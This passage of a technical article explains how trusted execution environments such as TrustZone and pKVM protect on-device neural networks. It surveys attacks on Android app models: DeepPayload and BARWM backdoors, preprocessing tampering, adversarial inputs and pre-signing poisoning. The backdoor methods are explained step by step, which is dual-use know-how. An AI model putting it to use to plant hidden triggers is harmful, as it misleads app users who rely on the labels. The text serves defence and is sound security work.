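# Protecting neural networks on phones and edge devices from manipulation with trusted execution environments

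## How a phone isolates code, and what it means to manipulate a model

A neural network consists of a program and a large file of numbers, called weights, that largely determine what the program does. Phones, cameras and microcontrollers increasingly run these networks themselves. This keeps photographs, fingerprints and messages off remote servers and avoids network delays, but it also leaves the weights and code on a device that the developer does not control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a device in which hardware shields code and data from the ordinary operating system. That operating system, such as Android or Linux, and its apps run outside the TEE, in the rich execution environment (REE).

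A TEE can protect a model's confidentiality and its integrity. Confidentiality means that nobody can read the model or its data without permission. Integrity means that nobody can change the model, its code or its result without permission, and to manipulate a model is to breach its integrity. A system can have either property without the other, and Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide to the TrustZone isolation scheme in Arm chips, gives an example of each. A phone maker does not need to hide new firmware, but the phone must reject a forged copy. A phone may also keep the key to its file system in encrypted form on ordinary flash storage, where malicious software can corrupt the key without learning it.

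Researchers built many of the TEEs for neural networks to stop theft rather than manipulation. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues) and *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both assume an attacker who wants to steal the weights. Hardware that stops an attacker from reading memory usually stops writes too, so these designs also give some integrity, but only to memory inside the TEE. They do not protect the photograph that comes in from the ordinary operating system or the label that goes back out to it.

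### From the developer's server to the screen

Suppose an Android app labels photographs. An attacker can interfere with it at six points: the model file, the weights in memory, the code that runs the model, the input, the output, and the version. Interfering with the version, called rollback, means restoring an older model that still has a valid signature.

Developers who use Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* upload the model with the app, in a pack of up to 1.5 GB. Google Play either installs the pack with the app, as an APK (Android's package format), or downloads it later into the app's internal storage. Packs update with the app, so anyone who can keep a phone on an old release of the app also keeps it on the old model.

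A phone often runs a different model file from the one it received. Many phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip block that speeds up neural-network arithmetic, and software must first compile the model into instructions for that particular chip. With LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices, the developer can compile the model in advance, or the phone can compile it at first start and cache the result in a directory that the app can write to. On one test device, preparing the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 7.5 seconds with compilation and 0.2 seconds from the cache. But the cache holds a second copy of the model, and checking the original file does not detect changes to that copy.

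The Android Open Source Project's *Compilation caching* guide divides the cache for a compiled model into two parts. One holds constant data such as transformed weights, where tampering should do no worse than produce bad output. The other may hold executable machine code. A malicious app that edits this part could run unverified code with the driver's permissions, so the driver must check a cryptographic hash before using it. This split is sensible for phone security, but bad output is the harm at issue for someone who relies on the model's labels, and the guide does not require a check on the weights. The guide covers Android's Neural Networks API, which Google deprecated in Android 15, although the underlying driver interface is still supported.

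The remaining steps in Google's *Get started with LiteRT* are to load the model into memory, build an interpreter for it, set the input values, run it and read the output values. Once loaded, the weights sit in memory as plain numbers, even if the file was encrypted. Wang and colleagues report that most apps leave their models unprotected, and that attackers can still extract the plain weights from the memory of apps that encrypt only the file. Extraction requires read access to memory, and an attacker who also has write access can change a loaded weight while the file on flash stays intact.

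The inference code consists of the interpreter, the chip vendor's libraries and the NPU driver. Someone who alters any of these can change what the model computes without changing the model itself. The input is a buffer of pixel values, which LiteRT lets the NPU read directly, without the main processor copying it first. The output is another buffer that holds one score per label, and the app picks the label with the highest score. An attacker who can write to the output buffer can therefore change which label the app picks without altering the model.

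### Four attackers

The weakest of the four attackers is another app on the same phone. Android gives each app its own user identity and sandbox, so this attacker cannot normally access another app's files or memory. But the apps share the NPU, its driver and the operating system, and a flaw in any of them may turn this attacker into a much stronger one.

A repackager takes a published app, swaps the model or the code, and distributes the result. Android requires a signature on every app, but the Android Open Source Project lets developers sign with certificates they generate themselves, without approval from a central authority. The altered app therefore carries a valid signature from a different key. Android will refuse it as an update to the original but will accept it as a new install. The repackager then controls all six points inside the app's process, even though the phone's operating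 system is intact.

The third attacker controls the operating system, either through a kernel exploit or because the phone's owner has deliberately taken it over. This attacker can read and write every app's memory, replace files after any check, and feed fabricated images to a model. TEEs exist mainly to defend against this kind of attacker. Wang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both assume that the attacker controls the whole REE, including the kernel.

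The fourth attacker has physical access to the device or a place in the supply chain. An attacker who has the device can probe or alter the memory chips outside the processor. An attacker with access to the developer's build system can change the model before anyone signs it, and every later check will pass, because a signature proves where a file came from, not that its contents are good. Moon and colleagues leave out attackers who tamper with the accelerator or its bus, and Wang and colleagues leave out physical attacks that read memory, since TrustZone does not encrypt it.

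### TrustZone

Arm's built-in TrustZone feature divides a chip into a "secure world", which holds the TEE, and a "normal world", which holds the REE. Arm processors also separate code by privilege in both worlds. Code runs at one of four exception levels, from EL0, the least privileged, to EL3, the most.

| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EL0 | Apps | Trusted applications |
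| EL1 | Linux kernel | TEE kernel, such as OP-TEE |
| EL2 | Hypervisor, if present | Partition manager, optional from Armv8.4 |
| EL3 | None | Secure monitor |

A processor core is in one world at a time, and only software at EL3 can switch it. If the photograph app wanted to use a model inside the TEE, the call would go roughly as follows, on Arm's account of a typical system:

1. A library in the app writes a request into memory that both worlds can see. This has to be normal-world memory, since the normal world can see no other.
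2. A driver in the Linux kernel executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call. Apps at EL0 cannot execute it.
3. The processor enters EL3. The secure monitor saves the register contents of the normal world, changes the bit that records which world is active, and loads the register contents of the secure world.
4. The TEE kernel starts the trusted application, which reads the request.

Because the request is in normal-world memory, a malicious kernel can rewrite it before the trusted application reads it, so Arm tells developers to treat everything that arrives from the normal world as possibly malicious. A trusted application can check that an image has the right dimensions, but it has no general way to tell whether the image came from the camera.

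The addressing scheme keeps the normal world out of secure memory. The chip has two physical address spaces, and Arm suggests thinking of the difference as one extra address bit. Address 0x8000 in the secure space and address 0x8000 in the normal space are different locations, and software in the normal world cannot produce a secure address. The extra bit travels with each access to the memory system, where further hardware enforces it. The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) divides main memory into secure and normal regions and rejects normal accesses to secure regions. Only secure software can change its settings. The TrustZone Protection Controller restricts access to the control registers of peripherals in the same way.

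The barrier restricts only software outside the secure world. Secure software can reach both address spaces, so an error in the secure world endangers everything on the phone. For this reason, designers try to minimize the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must all work correctly for a protection to hold.

TrustZone does not guarantee that a model runs at all. The Linux scheduler typically decides when the TEE gets processor time, so an attacker who controls the kernel can keep the TEE from running. Arm notes that a system can prevent this by giving secure interrupts priority, but designers usually accept the risk because a blocked service leaks nothing. That reasoning suits a film player better than a network that has to raise an alarm, since blocking the network also stops the alarm.

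### Why the secure world has little memory and no NPU

Moon and colleagues put the secure world's memory at typically 10 to 32 MB. Developers can change the size, since the processor does not impose it. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for OP-TEE, a widely used open-source TEE kernel, gives an example set-up with 32 MB, of which 30 MB goes to trusted applications. The small size reflects what the secure world was used for. According to Arm's *architecting more secure world with isolation and virtualization*, secure-world systems began with trusted boot and the handling of platform secrets, and later took on payments and media protection. None of these needs much memory, and the OP-TEE kernel itself took up about 244 KB in early 2016.

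Giving the TEE more memory leaves less for Android because of how the TZASC works. It protects only a few regions (up to nine in Arm's TZC-400 controller, eight in the system of Wang and colleagues), and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. A running phone scatters its data across memory in small pieces, so a large unbroken stretch is hard to find later. Manufacturers therefore usually set the secure region aside at start-up, and Android cannot use it even when the TEE is idle. ResNet-152 needs 240 MB for its roughly 60 million weights at four bytes each, and the language model Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB at one byte per weight, while phones have at most 24 GB in total.

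The NPU stays in the normal world for a similar reason. Ordinary apps use it for object detection, text recognition and photo editing, and manufacturers assign it to one world at start-up. Assigning it to the secure world would take it away from those apps. Moving it back and forth would require a driver in the secure world, but the chip vendor writes the driver for Linux, and it does not run on a TEE kernel. For the NPU in Rockchip's processors, Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to more than 60,000 lines of code, all of which would become part of the TCB.

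A developer who wants to protect a model with TrustZone alone can run it slowly on the main processor inside the TEE, send part of the work to an NPU that the attacker may control, or change how the secure and normal worlds share memory and hardware.

### Protected virtual machines

Another kind of TEE, the protected virtual machine, runs outside the secure world. A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software, with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines side by side. In a protected virtual machine, a small trusted hypervisor prevents the main operating system from accessing the machine's memory. Android's hypervisor for this is pKVM, which runs at EL2 in the normal world, one privilege level above the Linux kernel.

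The hypervisor's main tool is second-stage address translation. Apps use virtual addresses, which the processor converts using tables that the kernel at EL1 maintains. When the second stage is on, this conversion produces an intermediate address, which the processor then converts to a physical one using tables that only the hypervisor can edit. The kernel can change the first set of tables freely, but access to a page fails if the second set has no entry for it.

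The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* guide describes how pKVM uses this. At start-up, the bootloader enters the Linux kernel at EL2. The kernel then drops to EL1, leaving the hypervisor part at EL2. Android, the host, then owns all memory except the hypervisor's. To start a protected machine, the host donates pages of memory to it, and pKVM removes those pages from the host's second-stage table. If the host later accesses one of them, the processor raises an exception, and the offending process or the whole host kernel crashes. The protected machine can share chosen pages with the host to communicate. When the machine stops, pKVM wipes its memory before returning it to the host.

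These pages can lie anywhere in memory, whereas the TZASC needs an unbroken stretch. On a board with a Rockchip 3588 processor, Wang and colleagues found that the second lookup slowed ordinary benchmark programs by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst when the tables described memory in 4 KB pages. Larger pages reduce the slowdown, and pKVM uses them for the host where it can, but Wang and colleagues found that most mappings fall back to 4 KB once a language model takes up part of a fragmented memory.

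Second-stage tables restrict only the processor. A peripheral such as an NPU can bypass them through direct memory access, so a hostile host could use one to overwrite the weights inside a protected machine. An IOMMU prevents this by sitting between a peripheral and memory and limiting which pages the peripheral may read or write (Arm's version is the SMMU). pKVM requires one for every device capable of direct memory access, because the host could use any device without one to reach protected memory. Standard pKVM assigns all peripherals to the host, so a protected machine starts with a processor and memory but no NPU.

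The host could also attack a protected machine through the secure world, which can access all normal memory. It could ask a trusted application to write its result to a physical address that belongs to the protected machine, and the secure world might carry out the write. pKVM therefore intercepts the host's calls to the secure monitor and checks the memory-sharing requests among them. It still depends on correct software in the secure world, an assumption that Moon and colleagues state explicitly.

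According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security* guide, the EL2 part of pKVM has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the Linux kernel. The guarantee covers a virtual machine's memory and computation but, again, not its availability, since the host controls whether the machine runs. The guarantee also no longer holds once the owner unlocks the phone's bootloader, because the owner can then replace pKVM. Moon and colleagues add that pKVM protects against hostile software but not against people with physical access to the hardware.

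### Detecting a change

Isolation prevents changes to memory, but it does not protect files in flash storage or downloads. For those, the practical aim is to detect changes before using the data.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it, but nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A hash alone helps only if the attacker cannot replace it along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, and the phone checks it with the matching public key. The public key need not be secret, but an attacker must not be able to replace it, so in Arm's firmware example the phone keeps a hash of the key on the chip. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag, computed with a single secret key, that reveals any change to the data. Whoever holds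 the key can produce valid tags as well as check them, so a MAC is useful on a phone only if the key stays out of the attacker's reach, for instance inside the TEE.

Secure boot uses signatures to check software as the phone starts. The first code comes from read-only memory on the chip, and each piece of software checks the next one before starting it. Android's version is called Verified Boot. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, the chain runs from the bootloader through the boot partition to partitions such as system and vendor. Large partitions do not fit into memory for a single check, so the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* prescribes a tree of hashes for them. The phone hashes each block, then hashes the hashes until it reaches one signed root value, and checks data against that root at run time. A model that Google Play has downloaded into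 an app's internal storage lies outside these partitions, so a phone can pass Verified Boot even if the model has been altered.

Signatures and MACs do not expire on their own, so an attacker can roll a model back to an older version that still passes verification. If version 4 of a model repairs a known blind spot in version 3, the signature on version 3 remains valid. Arm's remedy for firmware is a hardware counter that can only increase. Each update raises the counter, and the phone rejects any image with a lower version number than the counter. A model needs its own counter, or must be part of a larger image that has one.

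Encryption alone does not show that a model's weights are unaltered or current. It hides the contents, but a phone can still decrypt altered data and get a different result. In one documented example, Android's encrypted storage for protected virtual machines, if someone outside the virtual machine alters a stored block, the system inside reads garbage and gets no error. A reader would notice garbage in a text document, but in a network with 8-bit weights, all 256 possible byte values are valid, so the network runs as usual and gives wrong answers. With some encryption methods, an attacker can also flip a chosen bit of a weight without knowing the key. The same Android storage has no rollback protection for single blocks, so an attacker who kept an old copy of a block can put it back. The old block will decrypt correctly, and the model will run on a mixture of old and new weights. The usual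 fix combines authenticated encryption, which adds a message authentication code (MAC), with a record of which version is current.

The other weak spot is timing, because a signature check at load time cannot detect later changes. If a program checks a file and then opens it again to use it, an attacker can swap the file in between. The Android guide on compilation caching therefore tells driver developers to copy the cached file into a private buffer, hash the buffer, and load the model from that same buffer. LiteRT can also run a model from a memory-mapped file, in which case the operating system may read some parts only when the program needs them, after the check. A private buffer is protected only from other apps. If an attacker controls the kernel, the copy, the check and the computation must all take place in memory that the kernel cannot write to, which is the strongest reason to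 use a TEE to protect integrity.

Remote attestation lets a distant party, such as a developer, check which software a phone is running through a statement signed by the phone's hardware. On Android, the statement can include a digest of the verified system, which the developer compares with a list of known good digests. It also shows whether the owner has unlocked the bootloader. The digest describes what the phone loaded at start-up, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the kernel.

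## How attackers have altered models in Android apps

Researchers who attack the models in Android apps usually begin by unpacking a published app and copying out the model file, which is often easy. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled code, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes a later survey in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

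These surveys measure confidentiality. Copying a model out of an app changes nothing on other people's phones, but an attacker can use the copy to build an altered version to plant on those phones, or to find inputs that the original will get wrong.

### DeepPayload: a trigger added to a finished model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain trigger. The model answers other inputs normally. The best-known early methods add the backdoor by training the model, which is hard once a developer has compiled it for phones. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a compiled model without training that model.

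A compiled model is a graph of arithmetic operations that leads from an input to an output. Li and colleagues left the original network as it was and added a second path beside it. This path contains a small network, the trigger detector, which estimates the probability that the trigger appears in the image. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the attack builds one from arithmetic. A number *m* is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. With *f(x)* as the original model's answer to image *x*, and *t* as the attacker's chosen answer, the altered model returns

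*m · t + (1 − m) · f(x)*

The detector does not depend on the victim model, so an attacker can train it once and add it to many apps. It has 30,625 parameters, compared with 3.5 million for MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones. To train it, Li and colleagues blended five photographs of the trigger object, at various sizes, angles and brightnesses, into 13,394 images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures.

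They then asked 30 people to photograph three triggers: a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. The detector recognised the trigger in 89.3% of the photographs with the icon, 73.2% of those with the mask and 58.1% of those with the letter. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's accuracy for the icon over all photographs, including those with no trigger. In tests on a Linux server rather than a phone, the backdoor added less than 2 milliseconds per image and lowered the accuracy of five standard classifiers by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points.

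Li and colleagues collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with models for TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT). An automated pipeline unpacked each app, altered its model and repackaged it. In 54 cases the app ran without crashing, which the paper counts as a successful attack. One of the 54 was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. Li and colleagues showed the trigger's effect in three kinds of app. A traffic-sign reader reported a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping", a face-login app misidentified a person holding the trigger as somebody else, and a banknote reader for blind people identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the altered apps, as expected for an attack that changes no program code.

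The attack failed on the other 62 apps for four reasons:

| Reason for failure | Apps |
| --- | --- |
| The app had protection against repackaging | 34 |
| The tool could not decode the model file | 18 |
| The model did not take colour images, for instance because it processed speech or text | 8 |
| The model used a number format that the detector could not handle | 2 |

Only the 34 apps in the first row had a defence that worked. The other 28 escaped because of gaps in a prototype, which Li and colleagues expect an attacker could fill. In a typical defence among the 34, the app checks its own signature as it runs and crashes if the signature is not the developer's. A determined repackager may be able to remove this check because it is part of the app's code. The check also covers only the package, so it may miss a model that the app downloads separately or keeps in shared storage, both of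 which Li and colleagues identify as other routes for attack. They advise developers to check the model file's own signature at run time, encrypt the file, and store and run the model in secure hardware.

### BARWM: a trigger that people cannot see

DeepPayload leaves two visible traces, an extra branch in the model and an odd object in the picture. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents BARWM, a method that avoids both. The attacker rebuilds the compiled model in a trainable form, retrains it on images that match its labels, and converts it back, which changes the weights but not the layers. To make the trigger, BARWM uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A separate network adds a faint pattern to each image that encodes a string known to the attacker, and the pattern differs from image to image.

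Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 apps, found models in 66 of them and extracted 89. Forty of these were image classifiers, and 11 of those had a clear enough purpose and labels for the researchers to attack them. The 11 include models that identify traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia. The table gives averages over the 11 models. BadNets is an older method that uses training to add a backdoor triggered by a fixed, visible mark.

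| Model | Trigger images that got the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | – | 91.22% |
| With DeepPayload | 83.88% | 87.90% |
| With BadNets | 95.34% | 90.83% |
| With BARWM | 96.38% | 91.15% |

The comparison with DeepPayload is probably too favourable to BARWM. Wei and colleagues used the hand-written letter as DeepPayload's trigger, which was the weakest of the three in the original tests. They also report that DeepPayload cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 68.08% to 31.36%, whereas Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.9 points on the same type of model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the payload disturbs how the larger network extracts features, which is hard to reconcile with a design in which the original network runs unchanged beside the payload. A detector that mistakenly found the trigger in many clean images would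 explain the loss better, though neither paper establishes the cause.

BARWM's low visibility helps it get past human reviewers and software that scans models for strange structures, a defence Li and colleagues had proposed. A hash check would still catch it, because retraining changes the weights. The attack is also harder to trigger than one that needs only a card held up to a camera, because the attacker has to compute BARWM's pattern for each picture. The steganography method behind it can survive printing and photography, but Wei and colleagues measured success on test images that they had altered digitally. They ran the experiments on a server and measured how often the models responded to the trigger, not how many apps would accept the altered file.

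### Changing the input and leaving the model alone

An app has to prepare a camera image before the model can use it, typically by resizing it, turning it upright and scaling its colour values. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked this step in *Beyond the Model*. They looked at 517 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, 320 of which used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made functions such as face detection. All ML Kit apps build the input image in much the same way, so one set of search rules can find the code that records its height, width and rotation, even if the developer has disguised the names in that code. The researchers changed those values and repackaged the apps.

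They were able to insert the code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56%, though this is not a count of measured model failures. The paper reports that most of a random selection stopped working normally. It illustrates two cases, a face detector and a tool that cuts people out of selfies, which both failed once the rotation was wrong. In a separate test with Google's sample code for face detection, larger values for height and width made detection slower.

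The attack is crude because it breaks recognition without letting the attacker choose the answer. It also works only if the victim installs the repackaged app. But the model file in these apps is identical to the developer's, so a signature check on the model would pass. Running the model inside a TEE would not help either if the preparation code stayed outside. The TEE would accept the image because its dimensions are valid and run the model correctly, but the answer would be wrong because the face is on its side. An attacker who can change the preparation code could also replace the image, for instance with a stored photograph of the phone's owner.

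Moving the preparation code into the TEE would stop the attack as Sang and colleagues carried it out. But the raw image would still come from a camera driver in the REE, so an attacker who controls the kernel could change the image before it reaches the TEE.

### Adversarial inputs, and why secret weights matter

An adversarial input contains a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the victim's copy of the model unchanged, so it still passes every integrity check.

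The quickest way to find such a change uses the model's gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight so that the model's error falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust each pixel so that the error rises. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, with size below a limit *ε*, that makes the error *L(f(x + δ), y)* large. A common method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps that raise the error and scales *δ* back whenever it exceeds the limit.

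This is a white-box attack, which requires the model's structure and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, but can query the model many times, or compute the change on a similar model, called a surrogate, in the hope that it also fools the real one. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, used surrogates against Android apps. Many developers start from a public model and retrain part of it, so they searched a public library for the parent of each app's model and built their surrogate from that. They fooled 38 of 53 apps.

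Some attacks on TensorFlow Lite models used surrogate models because TensorFlow Lite does not compute gradients, although its files contain the weights. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that the lack of gradient support gives little protection. They extracted 244 models from apps on Google Play and tried to convert them into a format that supports gradients. Existing tools converted 16, while their own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). All 18 of REOM's failures involved custom or outdated operations for which it found no equivalent.

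The paper's best-known result is that REOM raised the success rate of attacks from 10.23% to 89.03%. These figures do not describe the 244 models. Zhou and colleagues attacked nine classifiers, and both numbers come from a single one, trained on ImageNet. They also allow different amounts of change to the image, with a limit of 0.01 for the 89.03% and 1.0 for the 10.23%. And the lower figure is for an attacker with a surrogate, who still knows a good deal about the target. At equal limits the gap is wider on this classifier, but a second model from the same experiment shows how much the result varies:

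| Limit on the change | ImageNet model, full access | ImageNet model, surrogate | Skin-cancer model, full access | Skin-cancer model, surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 89.03% | 4.56% | 1.91% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.14% | 5.62% | 20.58% | 0.31% |
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 10.23% | 100% | 3.02% |

At the largest limit, attacks with full access succeeded more than 96% of the time on all nine models, while attacks using surrogates succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time. Full access mattered even more when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. At the same limit, those attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time with full access and at most 11% of the time with a surrogate.

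A TEE that hides the weights also helps protect the integrity of the model's answers, because it takes away the attacker's most effective method, even if its designers meant only to prevent theft. How much it helps depends on what else the attacker can learn. Huang and Chen identified the parent model by comparing layers and weights, and hiding the weights would make this harder. But Wei and colleagues found that most of the models they extracted came from two versions of MobileNet, so an attacker could often guess the parent.

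Even when a model is hidden, whoever holds the phone can query it as many times as they like. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that trained surrogate models on the outputs of ten real apps and succeeded 66.60% of the time on average. They also describe DeMistify, a tool that runs an app's model through the app's own code and worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

### Backdoors that the developer signs

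DeepPayload and BARWM alter a model after its release, so comparing it with the developer's original would reveal the change. An attacker with access to the training data or the build system can insert a backdoor before release. In BadNets, the attacker adds a mark to some training images and changes their labels to the target label. During ordinary training, the model learns to associate the mark with that label. The developer then unknowingly compiles, signs and ships the backdoored model.

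A backdoor added before signing, like any other change made then, passes every later check because the reference already contains it. A TEE then protects the backdoor along with the rest of the model. Accuracy tests are also unlikely to reveal it, since the BadNets models in Wei and colleagues' experiment lost only 0.39 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

Detection therefore has to happen before signing. Li and colleagues describe several methods. Neural Cleanse tests whether unusually small changes to an image can produce a particular label, which suggests that a trigger leads to that label. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little to normal answers, at some risk to accuracy. Both need further training or a large set of sample images, which a developer can provide but a phone generally cannot. A developer who starts from somebody else's pre-trained model also has to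 trust its source.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, lists quantization as one of three routes for backdoors in on-device models. Quantization, which normally happens after training, rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone. Developers should therefore test the quantized model that will go into the app as well as the original trained model.

### Which attacks the defences address

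Research on defences has concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed work published from 2019 to 2025. They report 71 papers in their introduction, but their selection table adds up to 61, with 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Six of the attack papers are about adversarial inputs and four are about theft. Of the defence papers, 27 are about protecting intellectual property, 10 are about protecting private data, and three are about integrity. None is about adversarial inputs.

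The review includes no defences against adversarial inputs, partly because it covers only papers presented as being about on-device or edge models, and methods that make a model harder to fool often apply to any model. One such method, training on adversarial examples, is practical even for microcontrollers, according to an earlier survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite. The count of three for integrity may also be low, since the review's tables list inference integrity among the threats that several other systems address. Still, the imbalance is large, so a developer who picks a published TEE design will probably get one that its designers evaluated against model theft.

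Few designs protect the path from the sensor to the model. To do so, a design would have to let only the TEE read the camera and send the image to the model without passing it through the REE. The nearest example in the review is Devlore, which gives isolated virtual machines on newer Arm chips protected access to peripherals. Even a perfectly protected path would not stop an attacker from showing the camera a trigger on a card.

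The table below compares the attacks with three protections. None of the attack papers tested a model inside a TEE, so the entries are inferred from how each attack works. They assume the attacker cannot remove the signature check or replace its key, and the TEE verifies the model when loading it. A load-time check detects any swapped file, including a phone's whole language model, but misses bits that an attacker flips in memory afterwards.

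| Attack | Signature check on the model at load time | Inference inside a TEE | TEE-protected path from the sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepPayload | Stops it | Stops it, and prevents changes after loading | No effect, since the trigger is a real object |
| BARWM | Stops it | Stops it, and prevents changes after loading | Blocks patterns added after capture, but perhaps not printed ones |
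| Altered input preparation | No effect, since the model is unchanged | No effect unless the preparation code is inside too | Stops it if the preparation code is inside too |
| Adversarial input | No effect | Makes it harder if the weights stay secret | Blocks changes made after capture, but not altered objects in view |
| Backdoor present before signing | No effect | No effect | Blocks only triggers added after capture |

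## Whole and split models in TrustZone, from Offline Model Guard to TEESlice

An attacker who controls a phone's operating system cannot alter a network that runs entirely inside a TEE. In *Offline Model Guard*, Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020) built such a system for a small network that recognises ten spoken words. Larger networks run too slowly this way, so other designers keep part of the network in the TEE and send the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator outside it. Most of these split designs are meant to keep the weights secret, and few check for wrong results from the accelerator.

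The measurements from before 2025 are outdated because they come from old hardware and from networks far smaller than many that phones run now, but newer systems still build on the same designs.

### A small network entirely inside an enclave

Bayerl and colleagues used a HiKey 960, a 2017 development board with a phone processor, because most phone makers do not let outside developers set up TrustZone. Their network runs in an enclave, a protected area of memory that holds a single program. They kept it out of the secure world, where the isolation between programs is weak and every added program gives attackers another way in. Instead they used Sanctuary, a 2019 system that creates enclaves in the normal world:

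1. Sanctuary loads the program into a stretch of memory and shuts down the least busy processor core.
2. It sets the TrustZone Address Space Controller so that only this core can use that memory.
3. It hashes the contents of the memory and restarts the core with a minimal operating system.
4. When the program ends, it wipes the memory, clears the core's own cache and gives both back to Linux.

Linux and the apps keep running on the other cores. Before the model's vendor sends anything, the enclave must supply a signed report containing the hash from step 3. The vendor then encrypts the model with a key derived from the enclave's public key and a random number, and the enclave stores the encrypted file in ordinary flash storage. The vendor sends the key separately when the enclave starts, so the phone needs a connection then but works offline afterwards.

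This protects integrity well. A changed program has a different hash, so the vendor would withhold the key. Once the enclave is running, Linux cannot write to the program, the weights or the intermediate results. Bayerl and colleagues make the key depend on the random number to prevent rollback to an older model. The secure world can also take sole control of the microphone and pass the recording to the enclave, so Linux cannot replace it. However, the protocol specifies no message authentication code for the stored model, so altered weights could go unnoticed. Linux can also change the recognised word after the enclave passes it to an ordinary app.

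The network is only 49 kB. It processed 100 one-second recordings in 387 milliseconds in the enclave and 379 milliseconds without protection, or about 4 milliseconds per word. It got 75% of the words right in both cases. These times exclude reading the microphone, which requires requests to the secure world that each add about 0.3 milliseconds.

The 2% overhead is relative to the same network on the same single core. Bayerl and colleagues state that their system has no inherent memory limit and could run Google's 80 MB dictation model, but they tested only the keyword network. Speed is the harder limit, since the enclave has no GPU or NPU. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings on the same type of board for Occlumency, a system that runs whole image classifiers in the TEE. The classifier ResNet-18 took 0.3 seconds for a 32×32-pixel image and 3.8 seconds for a 224×224-pixel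 image, which is too slow for live video.

### DarkneTZ: only the last layers inside

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts only the last layers in the TEE. A program in the normal world runs the early layers and writes their output to shared memory. The TEE then runs the remaining layers and returns the result.

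Mo and colleagues chose the last layers because these hold the most information about individual training examples. An attacker can use that information for membership inference, working out whether a particular photograph or record was in the training data. Hiding the output layer alone made the attack no more accurate than guessing.

They also used a HiKey 960, with 14 MB of secure memory for the program. Hiding the last layer of AlexNet or VGG-7, two image classifiers, added about 3% to the processor time for inference, and less than 2% for six larger networks, including ResNet-50. The paper's abstract reports an overhead of up to 10% for training with as many layers in the TEE as fit. A single inference with that many layers inside took up to ten times the processor time. Mo and colleagues attribute most of this increase to loading the TEE program and reserving secure memory, which the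 phone need not repeat for later inferences.

DarkneTZ does little for integrity. The early layers are in ordinary memory, where an attacker who controls Linux can change any of their weights. The attacker can also overwrite the shared memory with the early layers' recorded output for a different photograph, and the TEE will correctly compute the label of that photograph. If only the output layer is inside the TEE, the shared memory holds the class scores, so the attacker can pick the label directly.

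### ShadowNet and SOTER: disguised weights on the accelerator

An image classifier does most of its computation in linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the products. In MobileNets, a family of classifiers for phones, these layers account for about 99% of the running time. The layers between them apply simple non-linear functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) kept the non-linear layers in the TEE and sent the linear ones to the accelerator with disguised weights.

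In a convolutional network, each linear layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. ShadowNet multiplies each filter *w* by a secret number *λ* and adds a random filter *f*, called a mask:

*ŵ = λw + f*

For an input *x*, the accelerator computes *ŵ · x*, which equals *λ(w · x) + f · x*. The TEE then recovers the true value:

*w · x = (ŵ · x − f · x) / λ*

The TEE would save no work if it had to compute *f · x* itself, so ShadowNet adds the masks to the layer as extra filters, in shuffled order, and the accelerator computes those products too. With the settings in the paper, a layer of 64 filters grows to 76, so the 64 filters share 12 masks. ShadowNet also adds fresh random numbers to the data it sends out between layers, and the TEE subtracts their effect from the result.

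| Network on a HiKey 960 processor | Added time per image | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 137 ms | 61% |
| MiniVGG | 48 ms | 178% |
| MobileNets | 284 ms | 183% |
| ResNet-44 | 51 ms | 221% |

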